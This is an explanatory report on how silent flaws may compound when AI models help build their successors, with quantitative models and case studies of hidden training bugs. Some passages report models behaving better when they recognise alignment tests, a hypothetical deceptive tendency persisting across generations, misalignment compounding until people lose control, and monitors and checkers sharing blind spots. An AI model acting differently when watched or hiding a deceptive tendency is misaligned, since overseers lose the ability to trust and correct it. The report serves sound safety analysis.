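# Accumulation of undetected flaws when AI systems build their successors

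## How does one AI system come to help build the next?

When AI systems help build their successors, undetected flaws can accumulate as each system passes on mistakes that nobody noticed and the next adds its own. This worry has become practical because AI companies now give much of the work of making a new model to their existing models. For years, developers have had older models write some of the code used to create newer ones, as John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in the Associated Press explainer *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026). But "recursive self-improvement" usually refers to an AI system designing and training its own successor without human help, which no company has reported achieving.

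In this report, a *generation* is one AI model in a series whose earlier members helped to make the later ones. A *lineage* is a chain of models that share weights (the billions of numbers inside a model that training adjusts), training data, code or design decisions. Two models with entirely different weights still belong to one lineage if the same script cleaned the text for both. A *flaw* is any unintended property of a model or of the process that makes it. A *silent* flaw causes no crash and no visible drop in any measure the developers watch.

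### How developers make a model, and where AI does the work

Training begins with *pretraining*. Engineers collect trillions of words from web pages, books and code, and software splits them into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode grammar, facts and a good deal of programming skill. A large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so a company seldom repeats one just to test a different choice.

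AI systems write much of the software for this stage, including the programs that gather and filter text and those that spread the calculation over the chips. They also sort documents by quality and produce some *synthetic data*, which is training text written by AI. They can fix problems in the systems that run training, too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports how much of the company's own work its Claude models now do, describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. The crashes made it obvious that something was wrong, but the cause was hard to find. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers. By changing one setting at a time, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would have taken a person two or three days.

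A pretrained model continues text but does not yet reliably answer questions. *Supervised fine-tuning* changes that by running the same next-token training on a much smaller collection of good responses. People used to write most of these responses, but now an existing model often writes them and another model discards the poor ones. Engineers call it *distillation* when one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher).

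The next stage is *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a score called the *reward signal*, and the training software makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. For mathematics or programming, a checker can compute the score by comparing the answer with a known one or running tests. Essays and advice require a judge, and developers increasingly use a language model with written criteria. Models also write many of the tasks and tests. Training at this stage improves the model's performance on whatever the score measures, including anything it measures by mistake.

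*Testing* happens during training and again before release. Developers measure what the model can do and run alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour such as deception. AI systems help to write the test scenarios, play the user and grade the results. Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor sent AI agents to explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. In a November 2026 entry in the *Notes* of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, they report that recent models can increasingly tell the two kinds of test apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like bait. A model that recognises an alignment test may behave better in it than elsewhere.

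Throughout all of these stages, developers constantly run small experiments to choose the settings for the big run. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same exercise of this type, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions against reading these multiples as speedups of real training, since they depend on how inefficient the starting code was. A rewrite that changed the training in a way the checks did not cover would still count as a success.

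### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That figure covers only production code, and Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

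Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, estimated the real gain in research output. He used a standard economic model in which research output equals C^β × N^(1−β), where C is the amount of code, N is everything else a researcher produces, and β is the share of working time that went to coding before AI. If β is one half and N stays fixed, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the research. But AI may also use more lines for the same job. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, open-source developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold rise in code to about 4.4. A version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code then gives a roughly twofold gain in research. Kwa's central guess is a gain of 2.5 times.

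He says that if AI speeds up coding enough, researchers will no longer have time to read any code. This matters more for hidden flaws than the exact size of the speedup. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck, and it now also has Claude check every proposed change.

Anthropic has since published a measure based on tasks rather than lines of code. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes how the company drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records of July 2026 and rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude could carry out most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. More than 90% of the work was rated as collaboration or higher, and none was fully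 autonomous. Claude investigated how people carried out each task, and a separate Claude grader assigned the level. The measurement therefore has the weakness at the center of this report, since a blind spot common to Claude models would affect both the work and its rating.

METR, an outside organization, estimated the effect on speed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent eleven weeks with internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation and guessed that the main cause was AI itself. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding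 Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively put AI's share at about 80%. He also reports that the estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

"Well-specified" tasks here are those that a program or a language model can grade. METR therefore measured progress where scores exist, but a silent flaw by definition does not change any score that anyone watches. Models could improve twice as fast on such tasks with or without accumulating silent flaws, and the assessment cannot show which is happening.

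Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must speed up to double the pace of AI progress. (She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) Progress comes from computing power as well as better algorithms, so doubling the overall pace through algorithms alone would require them to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Improvements also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she estimates about ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is far lower, though he counted only coding agents and used figures from the spring. On either estimate, each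 person is now responsible for several times as much work as before.

### What people still decide

People still make most of the decisions in AI development. At Anthropic, they pick the problems, judge which results to trust and decide when to give up on an approach. METR also understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though the company's researchers saw signs that it might soon.

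One of Anthropic's own experiments gives an idea of how firm that boundary is. The company found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. In those cases, it preferred Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Human judgment therefore still adds something, at least by a Claude model's assessment.

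### Three kinds of flaw

A *bug* is code that does something other than what its author meant. Suppose a script is meant to delete duplicate documents from the training text but compares only their first lines. It will throw out thousands of different court rulings because they all open with the same heading. Pretraining still runs normally, but the finished model is worse at legal questions than it should be.

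A *mistaken design choice* is a wrong decision that the code implements correctly. For example, a team might choose the proportions of different languages in the training text by testing several mixtures on a small model. If a different mixture is best for a large model, the large model will be weaker in Swahili than it needed to be. Code review won't find the error because the code has no bug, and nobody has trained a second large model on the better mixture to reveal the difference.

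An *unwanted tendency* is a flaw in how the model itself behaves. For example, the people who rate a model's answers may unintentionally give higher marks to answers that agree with them, and the model then learns to go along with users who are mistaken. In this case the tendency comes from a design choice (whose ratings to use, and how), but a bug in a grading program could also produce it.

Bugs, design choices and unwanted tendencies carry over to later systems in different ways. A bug stays in a file until someone edits the file. A design choice survives as a default setting that the next team has no particular reason to question. An unwanted tendency can reach a later model through the text the earlier model writes or the answers it grades.

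### The argument in four premises

Anthropic raises this concern only about unwanted tendencies, and only for a future in which AI systems build their successors by themselves. It suggests that the "rare occurrences of misalignment present in today's models could compound" from model to model, becoming more common and harder to understand until people lose control. It also suggests the opposite could happen: models might be well enough aligned, and good enough at research, to solve alignment problems that people have not solved, or wise enough to stop development if they could not. Developers, it adds, may be unable to build the tools they would need to determine which of these is happening. Anthropic presents all of this as conjecture, without supporting experiments or calculations.

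The same fear, widened to bugs and design choices and freed from the assumption of full autonomy, comes to four premises:

1. Flaws arise in the making of each generation.
2. Some of them escape detection.
3. Some of those that escape pass to the next generation.
4. Developers and their tools remove inherited flaws more slowly than new ones arrive.

If all four hold, each generation carries more flaws than the last. Whether it is also more dangerous depends on which flaws it has, since many small inefficiencies may matter less than one tendency to deceive.

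Few people would dispute the first premise, which was just as true when people wrote all the code. Even with Claude as the judge, Claude clearly succeeded without correction in only 76% of sessions on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks in May 2026.

For the second, the later evidence includes models that worked well despite errors in their training code, and a single training fault that reached several released models. Existing oversight is partly aimed at other problems. Anthropic has a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by its AI agents, but a script that compares only first lines is not a dangerous action. In August 2026, the monitor stopped about 0.002% of more than a billion actions. IT之家 reports that another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and about 50 of those go to a person.

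The third premise needs different evidence for different kinds of flaw. The history of widely reused software shows how long bugs and poor design choices can last once other people build on them. The evidence on tendencies comes from experiments in which one model learns from another's output. Some of these experiments continue over many generations to test whether a trait grows, stays the same or fades.

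Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. In Anthropic's hopeful outcome, this premise is false, because models that are well disposed and good at research would remove old flaws faster than they introduced new ones. The relevant evidence concerns which flaws ordinary performance feedback removes, harmful mutations in living populations, comparisons with independently built models, and whether an AI system repairs the flaws it inherits. The fourth premise is also the only one that compares two rates, so it needs some arithmetic before the evidence can settle it.

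## When do small errors add up over generations?

Anthropic put no numbers on its concern that misalignment could compound. Jack Clark, who co-founded the company and co-wrote that piece, had already done so in his newsletter, Import AI. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) wrote that an alignment technique that is 99.9% accurate would be 95.12% accurate after 50 generations and 60.5% accurate after 500. He also gave a roughly 60% chance that a leading model will be able to train its own successor by the end of 2028, so he considers the problem fairly close.

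If each generation retains 99.9% of the previous one's accuracy, the fraction of the original accuracy left after n generations is 0.999^n. That is 95.1% after 50 generations and 60.6% after 500, and it falls below half after 693. The result depends heavily on the share retained per generation. At 99%, accuracy falls to 60.5% of the original in only 50 generations, while at 99.99% it is still above 95% after 500.

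Clark doesn't define "accurate", so his result can be read in two ways. If 99.9% is the chance that each generation comes out aligned, there is a 39% chance that at least one of the 500 does not, and developers could look for the generation where things went wrong. If 99.9% is instead the share of good behaviour that each model passes on, the 500th model has certainly lost about two fifths of the original, but developers would find almost nothing wrong with any single generation.

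### What the calculation assumes

The same formula appears in research on how many steps a language model can carry out without a mistake. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it as a rough guide in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They state that it assumes every step has the same chance of success, whatever happened in earlier steps, and that no error is ever corrected. Clark's version also assumes that every loss matters equally, and it treats alignment as a single number.

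The loss may not be the same in every generation. In Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an AI agent faces a constant risk of failure throughout a task, so its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a curve with an extra parameter, k, for how the risk changes during the task. The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is lower. The values for AI agents cluster around 0.6. If generations followed the same curve, which nobody has tested, Clark's technique would still be about 96% accurate after 500 generations. The losses could also grow, because Clark warns that alignment techniques may break once AI systems are much smarter than their supervisors.

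Losses can also depend on one another. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, note that dependence between steps can make the true chance of an error-free run much higher or lower than the simple formula gives. One gap in a lineage's tests might let the same kind of damage through repeatedly, while a lineage without that gap loses nothing.

A single number also probably cannot describe alignment. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for monitoring AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, combines changes in the meaning, wording, structure and statistical distribution of a system's output into one index, and checks safety constraints separately. A model that became more polite and more deceptive could keep the same overall score on many such indexes.

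The most important assumption is that nobody repairs the errors. Because of it, Clark concludes that an alignment approach must be "100% accurate", with a theoretical reason to expect it to stay so. That standard may be impossible to meet. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a limit on programs that check proposed changes to an AI agent. If the proposals can refer to themselves, no checker that always reaches a verdict can both reject every false improvement and accept every real one. Developers can get the guarantee back by limiting the number of proposals and the length of each test, but then it covers only the score that the test measures, so a flaw that doesn't affect the score would get through.

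A long process can succeed despite imperfect steps if something corrects the errors as they occur. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes just over a million moves, and a model that gets 1% of moves wrong should fail after about a hundred. The researchers gave each move to a separate call to the model, asked for several answers, and accepted one when it led every other by a set number of votes. The system made every move correctly. By their formula, a model that is right 99% of the time and needs a lead of four votes makes a wrong move about once in 96 million.

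Voting corrects errors only if the right answer is more common than any particular wrong one. If every voter has the same blind spot, they can all make the same mistake, and adding voters won't correct it. Engineers call it *correlated failure* when two systems fail on the same inputs more often than independent systems would. Checkers that descend from the same models as the work they check may share its blind spots, so we can't assume that a lineage relying on them will repair its errors.

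### New flaws and repairs

A better model of a lineage includes repairs. The numbers below are illustrations, since nobody has measured them for a real series of AI models. Let S(t) be the number of flaws in generation t. Each new generation adds u flaws, and each flaw it inherits has a probability d of being found and removed:

S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + u

The number of flaws stops changing when removals equal arrivals, or d × S = u. It therefore settles at u/d.

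Suppose each generation adds ten flaws to a lineage that starts with none. If developers remove half of the inherited flaws each time, the count goes 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 and levels off at 20. If they remove only 1%, it reaches about 96 after ten generations and is still climbing towards 1,000. The average flaw lasts 100 generations at the 1% rate, compared with two when developers remove half.

This model can also reproduce Clark's figure. If serious flaws arrive at random, on average once in a thousand generations, and are never removed, the expected number after 500 generations is 0.5, and the chance of having none is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Even quite poor repair improves this considerably. If each generation has a 1% chance of removing any given flaw, the chance of having none rises to about 91%, and with a 50% chance of removal it is 99.8%.

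That comparison ignores any permanent damage a flaw does before someone removes it. Wang and colleagues include such damage in a model of a single AI agent's run. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. Only about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If a run with an error also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, five times its chance of failing, about six in ten runs survive and four in ten still fail.

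A flaw can be detected and still not be removed. The same researchers had an AI model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 31% of them, something flagged that the run had gone off course, but no response ever removed the error. The analysis excluded runs that recovered and succeeded, so this figure cannot serve as an estimate of d.

AI agents may also leave old components in place unless someone tells them to clean up. In *AI stuxnet; cursed Muon optimizer; and positive alignment*, Clark describes a test in which Prime Intellect had two coding agents try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Over about 10,000 runs, both beat the human baseline. But they tended to keep adding components and "rarely run pruning rounds" to try removing old ones. A useless component can stay in the code for a long time if the score keeps improving.

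Automation can raise both u and d, but only u can grow without limit. If AI let the developers of the lineage that settled at 20 flaws write eight times as much code, with as many flaws per line as before, each generation would add 80 flaws. Even if the developers removed every inherited flaw, those 80 would remain. Catching flaws before they enter the code would lower u. Anthropic estimates that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai before they reached users. That estimate covers only bugs that caused incidents, so it doesn't show how many silent bugs the reviewer would catch.

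### Flaws that cause other flaws

A bug in a test can let other bugs through, so the rate at which flaws arrive can rise as they accumulate, rather than staying fixed as assumed so far. Suppose a software update makes a grading program skip all questions about medicine and report the score on the remaining questions as the full score. Later changes could make the model worse at medicine without anyone noticing. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a similar loop in which developers revise an AI evaluator using outputs the evaluator selected earlier. This can reinforce its blind spots with each round.

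Let r be the average number of new flaws that each existing flaw causes per generation. The equation becomes:

S(t+1) = (1 − d + r) × S(t) + u

Suppose each generation adds u flaws from outside, each existing flaw leads to r more on average, and repairs remove a fraction d of existing flaws. As long as u is above zero, the total settles at u/(d − r) if r is smaller than d. If r equals d, repairs cancel the flaws that come from other flaws, and the total grows by u every generation. If r is larger than d, the total grows exponentially.

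The table takes u = 10 and d = 0.10, again starting from zero.

| New flaws per existing flaw (r) | After 10 generations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 185 | 199 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 0.15 | 126 | about 2,090 | about 26,100 |

After ten generations the three lineages look similar, and a company that could count only some of the flaws might not be able to tell the lineages apart. After a hundred generations, one lineage has levelled off and another has 26,100 flaws. A short record without disaster is therefore weak evidence that r is below d.

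The condition is similar to the one for an epidemic. A flaw lasts 1/d generations on average and causes r others in each, so it causes r/d in total. The number of flaws keeps growing if each one causes at least one more before someone removes it. (Biologists study related problems in the accumulation of harmful mutations, including Muller's ratchet and the error threshold.)

There is some evidence that flaws cause more flaws, although it comes from individual projects and tasks. In *The Broken Windows Theory Applies to Technical Debt*, Levén, Broman and colleagues (2022) had 29 software developers extend existing systems, some in good shape and others full of technical debt, meaning poor solutions that make later changes harder. Developers working on the worse systems were more likely to rewrite functions that already existed, choose uninformative variable names and add other faults.

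Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as words came in. They then varied how many wrong totals appeared in the record of earlier turns. Models made more new errors when the record contained more, and larger models were no more resistant. Models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect. This suggests that r might fall as models improve, at least for mistakes in the text a model is given.

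Some flaws cause harm by lowering d, the removal rate. In the lineage that settles at 20 flaws, suppose a bug in the tests halves d from 50% to 25%. The total will now settle at 40, even though the bug creates no new flaws, because the others last longer.

The total can also grow without bound when r is zero, if developers have limited time for repairs. Using a constant d means assuming that twice as many flaws lead to twice as many fixes. But if a team can fix at most 50 flaws per generation and 80 arrive, the total grows by at least 30 each generation. This case is plausible because human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic.

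### What decides the outcome

Whether small errors add up depends mainly on how often developers detect and remove inherited flaws, how many further flaws each one causes, and how many generations pass. If developers remove a constant fraction of flaws each generation, the number of new flaws affects how large the total gets but not whether it levels off. Evidence about which flaws ordinary performance feedback reveals is therefore more useful for predicting accumulation than another estimate of how many mistakes AI systems make.

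The number of generations matters little when flaws are removed quickly. At d = 0.5 and r = 0, a lineage reaches 97% of its final total after five generations. When flaws are removed slowly, a lineage has far more of them after 500 generations than after ten. Existing studies cover only the short end of that range. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites evidence that alignment can shift over a limited sequence of updates but leaves open what happens over longer ones.

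More frequent generations can also lower the removal rate per generation, d. Suppose an annual audit finds and fixes half of all old flaws, and each generation adds ten new ones. If a company makes one generation a year, d is 0.5 and the total settles at 20 flaws. If it starts making ten generations a year and the audits fix old flaws no faster, d falls to about 0.067 and the total settles near 150.

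### Why counting flaws does not measure harm

Wang and colleagues describe an agent run in which the number of actions is a poor measure of the damage. The agent, working in a simulated company, had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Restarting the agent would have ended the waiting but left the account with the wrong name.

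A rare but severe flaw can account for most of the expected harm in a lineage of AI systems, even when small flaws are far more numerous. Suppose each generation adds ten small inefficiencies, each doing one unit of harm, and developers remove half of the inherited ones. Suppose also that a tendency to deceive arises once in a hundred generations on average, does 1,000 units of harm, and has a 1% chance per generation of being removed. After ten generations, the lineage has about 20 inefficiencies and roughly a 9% chance of having the deceptive tendency, which accounts for more than 80% of the expected harm. Removing half of the inefficiencies would cut the number of flaws almost in half but reduce the expected harm by less than a tenth.

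## Why can a model work well when its training code is wrong?

Mistakes in training code are unusually easy to miss because the code runs without an error message, the model keeps improving, and the finished model is useful. A mistake can therefore stay in place for years and affect every model the code trains.

### Why wrong code still trains

At each step of training, the software computes the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. It then computes the *gradient*, which describes how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure, called *gradient descent*, works on whatever number the code produces, so if a bug changes the calculation slightly, it lowers the wrong loss. A model that does well on the wrong loss usually does fairly well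 on the right one too, so it still learns.

Computers also multiply and add wrong numbers the same way as right ones, so training can continue despite an error. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that enlarged its training images to 1,024 pixels a side instead of the correct 224. Training became much slower, but the loss and accuracy kept changing as they would in any run. In another program, all the data-loading processes started from the same random seed, so they fetched the same examples.

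Nobody knows in advance what loss a new language model should reach, so developers can't tell that a model is 1% worse than it should have been. They can sometimes check new code against an older version they trust by comparing the numbers inside each calculation. But *TTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for such comparisons, explains that modern training uses number formats with large rounding errors. Two correct programs can therefore produce different numbers, which makes a small difference caused by a bug hard to recognise.

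### A loss averaged the wrong way

One widespread bug involved a simple average. Training works best when each update to the weights draws on a large batch of text, but a large batch may not fit in a chip's memory. With *gradient accumulation*, the software splits the batch into pieces, computes a gradient for each, adds the gradients and updates the weights once. The result should be the same as if it had processed the whole batch at once.

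Suppose a batch has two pieces. The first contains 10 tokens, each with a loss of 3, and the second contains 90 tokens, each with a loss of 1. The correct average loss per token is (30 + 90) / 100 = 1.2. The faulty code averaged the two pieces' averages, 3 and 1, and got 2. Each token in the short piece therefore counted for 1/20 of the result and each token in the long piece for 1/180, when every token should have counted for 1/100. A token in the short piece had nine times as much influence as one in the long piece.

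The faulty code's loss looks normal. If the long piece had been harder, with a loss of 3 per token against 1 for the short piece, the code would still have reported 2, which is lower than the true average of 2.8. In both cases, gradient descent improves the model's predictions on both pieces, though it gives the short one too much weight.

The company Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a popular library for training and running language models. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the bug to the default loss function that came with each model in the library as a convenience. This function averaged the loss over whatever batch it received, which was correct for a single batch. The library's training program then used the same function on each piece of a larger batch and averaged the results. Both parts worked as intended, but combining them this way was a mistake.

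*Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), which announced a fix from the software company Unsloth, says that one researcher noticed the discrepancy in 2021 and another rediscovered it in October 2024. Some people had blamed rounding errors, but the discrepancy remained when researchers used more precise numbers. The Unsloth developers then removed the division by the number of tokens, and the loss curves for different ways of splitting the batch matched, which showed that the division was at fault. Hugging Face had a fix within a day of hearing from Unsloth.

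It is less clear how much harm the bug did. Unsloth fine-tuned a model with the same batch split into different numbers of pieces. As the number of pieces increased, the distance between the final weights and those of an unsplit run rose from 0.0196 to 0.0286. This shows that the bug changed the weights, but not how much worse the models performed. People found the bug only because gradient accumulation has an exact equivalent to compare it with, which most choices in training code lack.

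### Copies that drifted apart

Hugging Face had run into a different silent bug two years earlier, while training BLOOM-176B, a language model with 176 billion weights. *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* reports that the run lasted from March to July 2022 and used about a million compute hours. A model that size doesn't fit on one GPU, the type of chip that does the calculations, so the software split the large layers among several. Each GPU kept its own full copy of some very small layers, which hold less than 1% of the weights, and these copies were supposed to stay identical.

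The copies slowly drifted apart because of a bug in the *optimizer*, the part of the software that turns gradients into changes to the weights. It used *gradient clipping*, which shrinks unusually large gradients so that one odd batch can't change the weights too much. For the small layers, the optimizer clipped gradients only on the first GPU, so the copies received different updates.

The loss curve still looked normal. Each GPU trained its share of the large layers alongside its own copy of the small ones, so the two could presumably adapt to each other. The problem would have appeared when someone merged everything into a single model, which might not have happened until the end of the run. Jiang and colleagues recount that the developers found that the copies had drifted apart after ten days, and only because they were investigating another error. Repairs took between four and twelve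 more days, depending on which of the researchers' accounts one uses.

To see what merging would have done, the researchers trained a much smaller model with the same bug. Merging its copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 training steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. The ordinary training measurements did not show this growing damage.

The BLOOM developers had chosen BF16 as this optimizer's number format because the loss repeatedly exploded when they trained with an older format, FP16. Switching to BF16 and clipping the gradients helped, but the fix also introduced a failure that was much harder to notice.

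### Two programs that disagree about the same model

BF16 was later implicated in a more widespread problem in reinforcement learning, where developers usually use two programs. A fast one generates the model's attempts at a task, and the other calculates how to change the weights. Both load the same weights, so they should compute the same probability for any given token.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that the program that generates a model's attempts and the program that trains the model on them often give different probabilities for the same token. For certain tokens, one program gave a probability of 1 and the other gave 0. The calculations that adjust the weights therefore wrongly assumed that the attempts came from the model as the training program computes it.

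Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, traced the disagreement mainly to rounding. BF16 and FP16 both use 16 binary digits per number, but BF16 covers a far wider range of sizes with less precision. The next number above 1 is about 1.0078 in BF16 and about 1.0010 in FP16. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. In BF16, adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 again, because the sum rounds down, and adding another 0.003 still gives 1. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.006, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. The two programs add numbers in different orders, and these differences can build up over a long answer.

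A normal benchmark wouldn't have revealed this. The researchers tested one model on a set of mathematics competition problems in BF16, FP16 and a 32-bit format, and it scored between 50.4% and 51.5% in all three. During reinforcement learning, however, switching from BF16 to FP16 nearly eliminated the disagreement and made training more stable. BF16 had become the default because it made pretraining easier, and developers kept using it for reinforcement learning, which needs precision more than range. In the terms used earlier, this was a mistaken design choice.

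A later paper, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), measures how much damage the disagreement does by itself, using a generating program whose probabilities exactly match the training program's. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter model with this program and with a standard one, keeping everything else the same. The average reward rose to 0.574 and then fell to 0.255 with the standard program, but reached 0.753 with the matching one. On a smaller model, they also checked whether each update changed token probabilities in the intended direction. During the first ten steps, 17.3% of the changes went the wrong way with the standard program, and none did with the matching one.

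A drop in reward that large is easy to notice, but the warning signs can come late. In one run with the smaller model, reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, while a standard measure of how far each update moved the model stayed close to its value in the healthy run. The average disagreement per token between the two programs was also small, because the problem came from a few extreme tokens. *LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a model that handles text, images and audio, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in one program and about 0.01 in the other. The other tokens in the same sequence differed by only about 0.001 on average.

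Even when a training run visibly collapses, a team can't tell the cause from the collapse alone, because badly chosen settings or a faulty reward signal can also produce one. The team may decide that its new method doesn't work and drop it, leaving the mismatch in place for the next experiment. In September 2026, researchers were still studying where the mismatch arises and how best to correct it, as in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

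### Errors that a capable model recovers from

Anthropic had three bugs at about the same time in the software that runs its finished models. The bugs did not change any weights, but they show how faults in the software around a model can go unnoticed when the model itself is good. Such faults could also affect successor models, since the models that write training data or grade answers depend on similar software.

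Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes how some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began on August 5 to go to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how the company balanced traffic increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A second bug, introduced on August 25, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

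The third bug was the hardest to diagnose. In December 2024, engineers had found that the software sometimes discarded the most probable next token, because two calculations that should have agreed used different levels of precision. They added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and this could depend on unrelated operations or on whether debugging tools were switched on.

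Users started to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late in the month and deployed its first fixes in early September. Its benchmarks had missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If the model picks a bad token and then corrects itself, it can still get the answer right and pass the test. More capable models may therefore make some faults in their own software harder to find. Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software and by running quality checks continuously on its live systems.

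### Neurons that stop learning

A flaw can also hide in a method that thousands of experiments appear to support. Developers have used the optimizer Muon for models up to the largest scale. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) found that Muon can leave some of a model's neurons, small units of calculation that each have their own row of weights, almost unused. Muon adjusts a whole layer's update together, and in layers with more rows than columns, some rows can change very little. A neuron whose weights change very little contributes little to the output, so its next gradient is also small, and it may never recover. Clark reported on an earlier version of the work, in which more than a quarter of the neurons were effectively dead by the 500th training step.

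The researchers looked for the same problem in two models that other companies had released. In Rnj-1, which has 524,288 neurons of this type, they classified about 5,600 as dead, nearly all in the first ten layers. In Laguna-XS.2, about 28% of the neurons in the first layer were dead. Almost all of the dead neurons were dead on ordinary text, mathematics and code, so they probably weren't specialized for one kind of input. The researchers call this check preliminary because they could examine only the finished models, not their training.

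They also trained small models with Muon and with Aurora, their replacement for it. At 1.1 billion weights, the Aurora model scored 38.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the Muon model scored 29.7%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. But the two models' averages on the other seven tests were almost identical, at 59.8% and 59.7%, so a team that hadn't included MMLU would have seen no reason to replace Muon.

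Dead neurons alone can't explain that gap. A simpler variant of Muon also prevented neurons from dying, but scored only 29.1% on MMLU. Aurora differs from that variant in other ways, any of which might explain its better result. So there is stronger evidence that Muon leaves part of a network unused than that this hurts performance much.

### How many silent bugs researchers have found

An early survey, *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), collected 1,168 resolved problem reports on Keras, a programming interface for the machine-learning library TensorFlow, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In 2025, Jiang and colleagues assembled 88 more, mostly from PyTorch, the library that most AI researchers now use, and DeepSpeed, which spread BLOOM's training over many GPUs.

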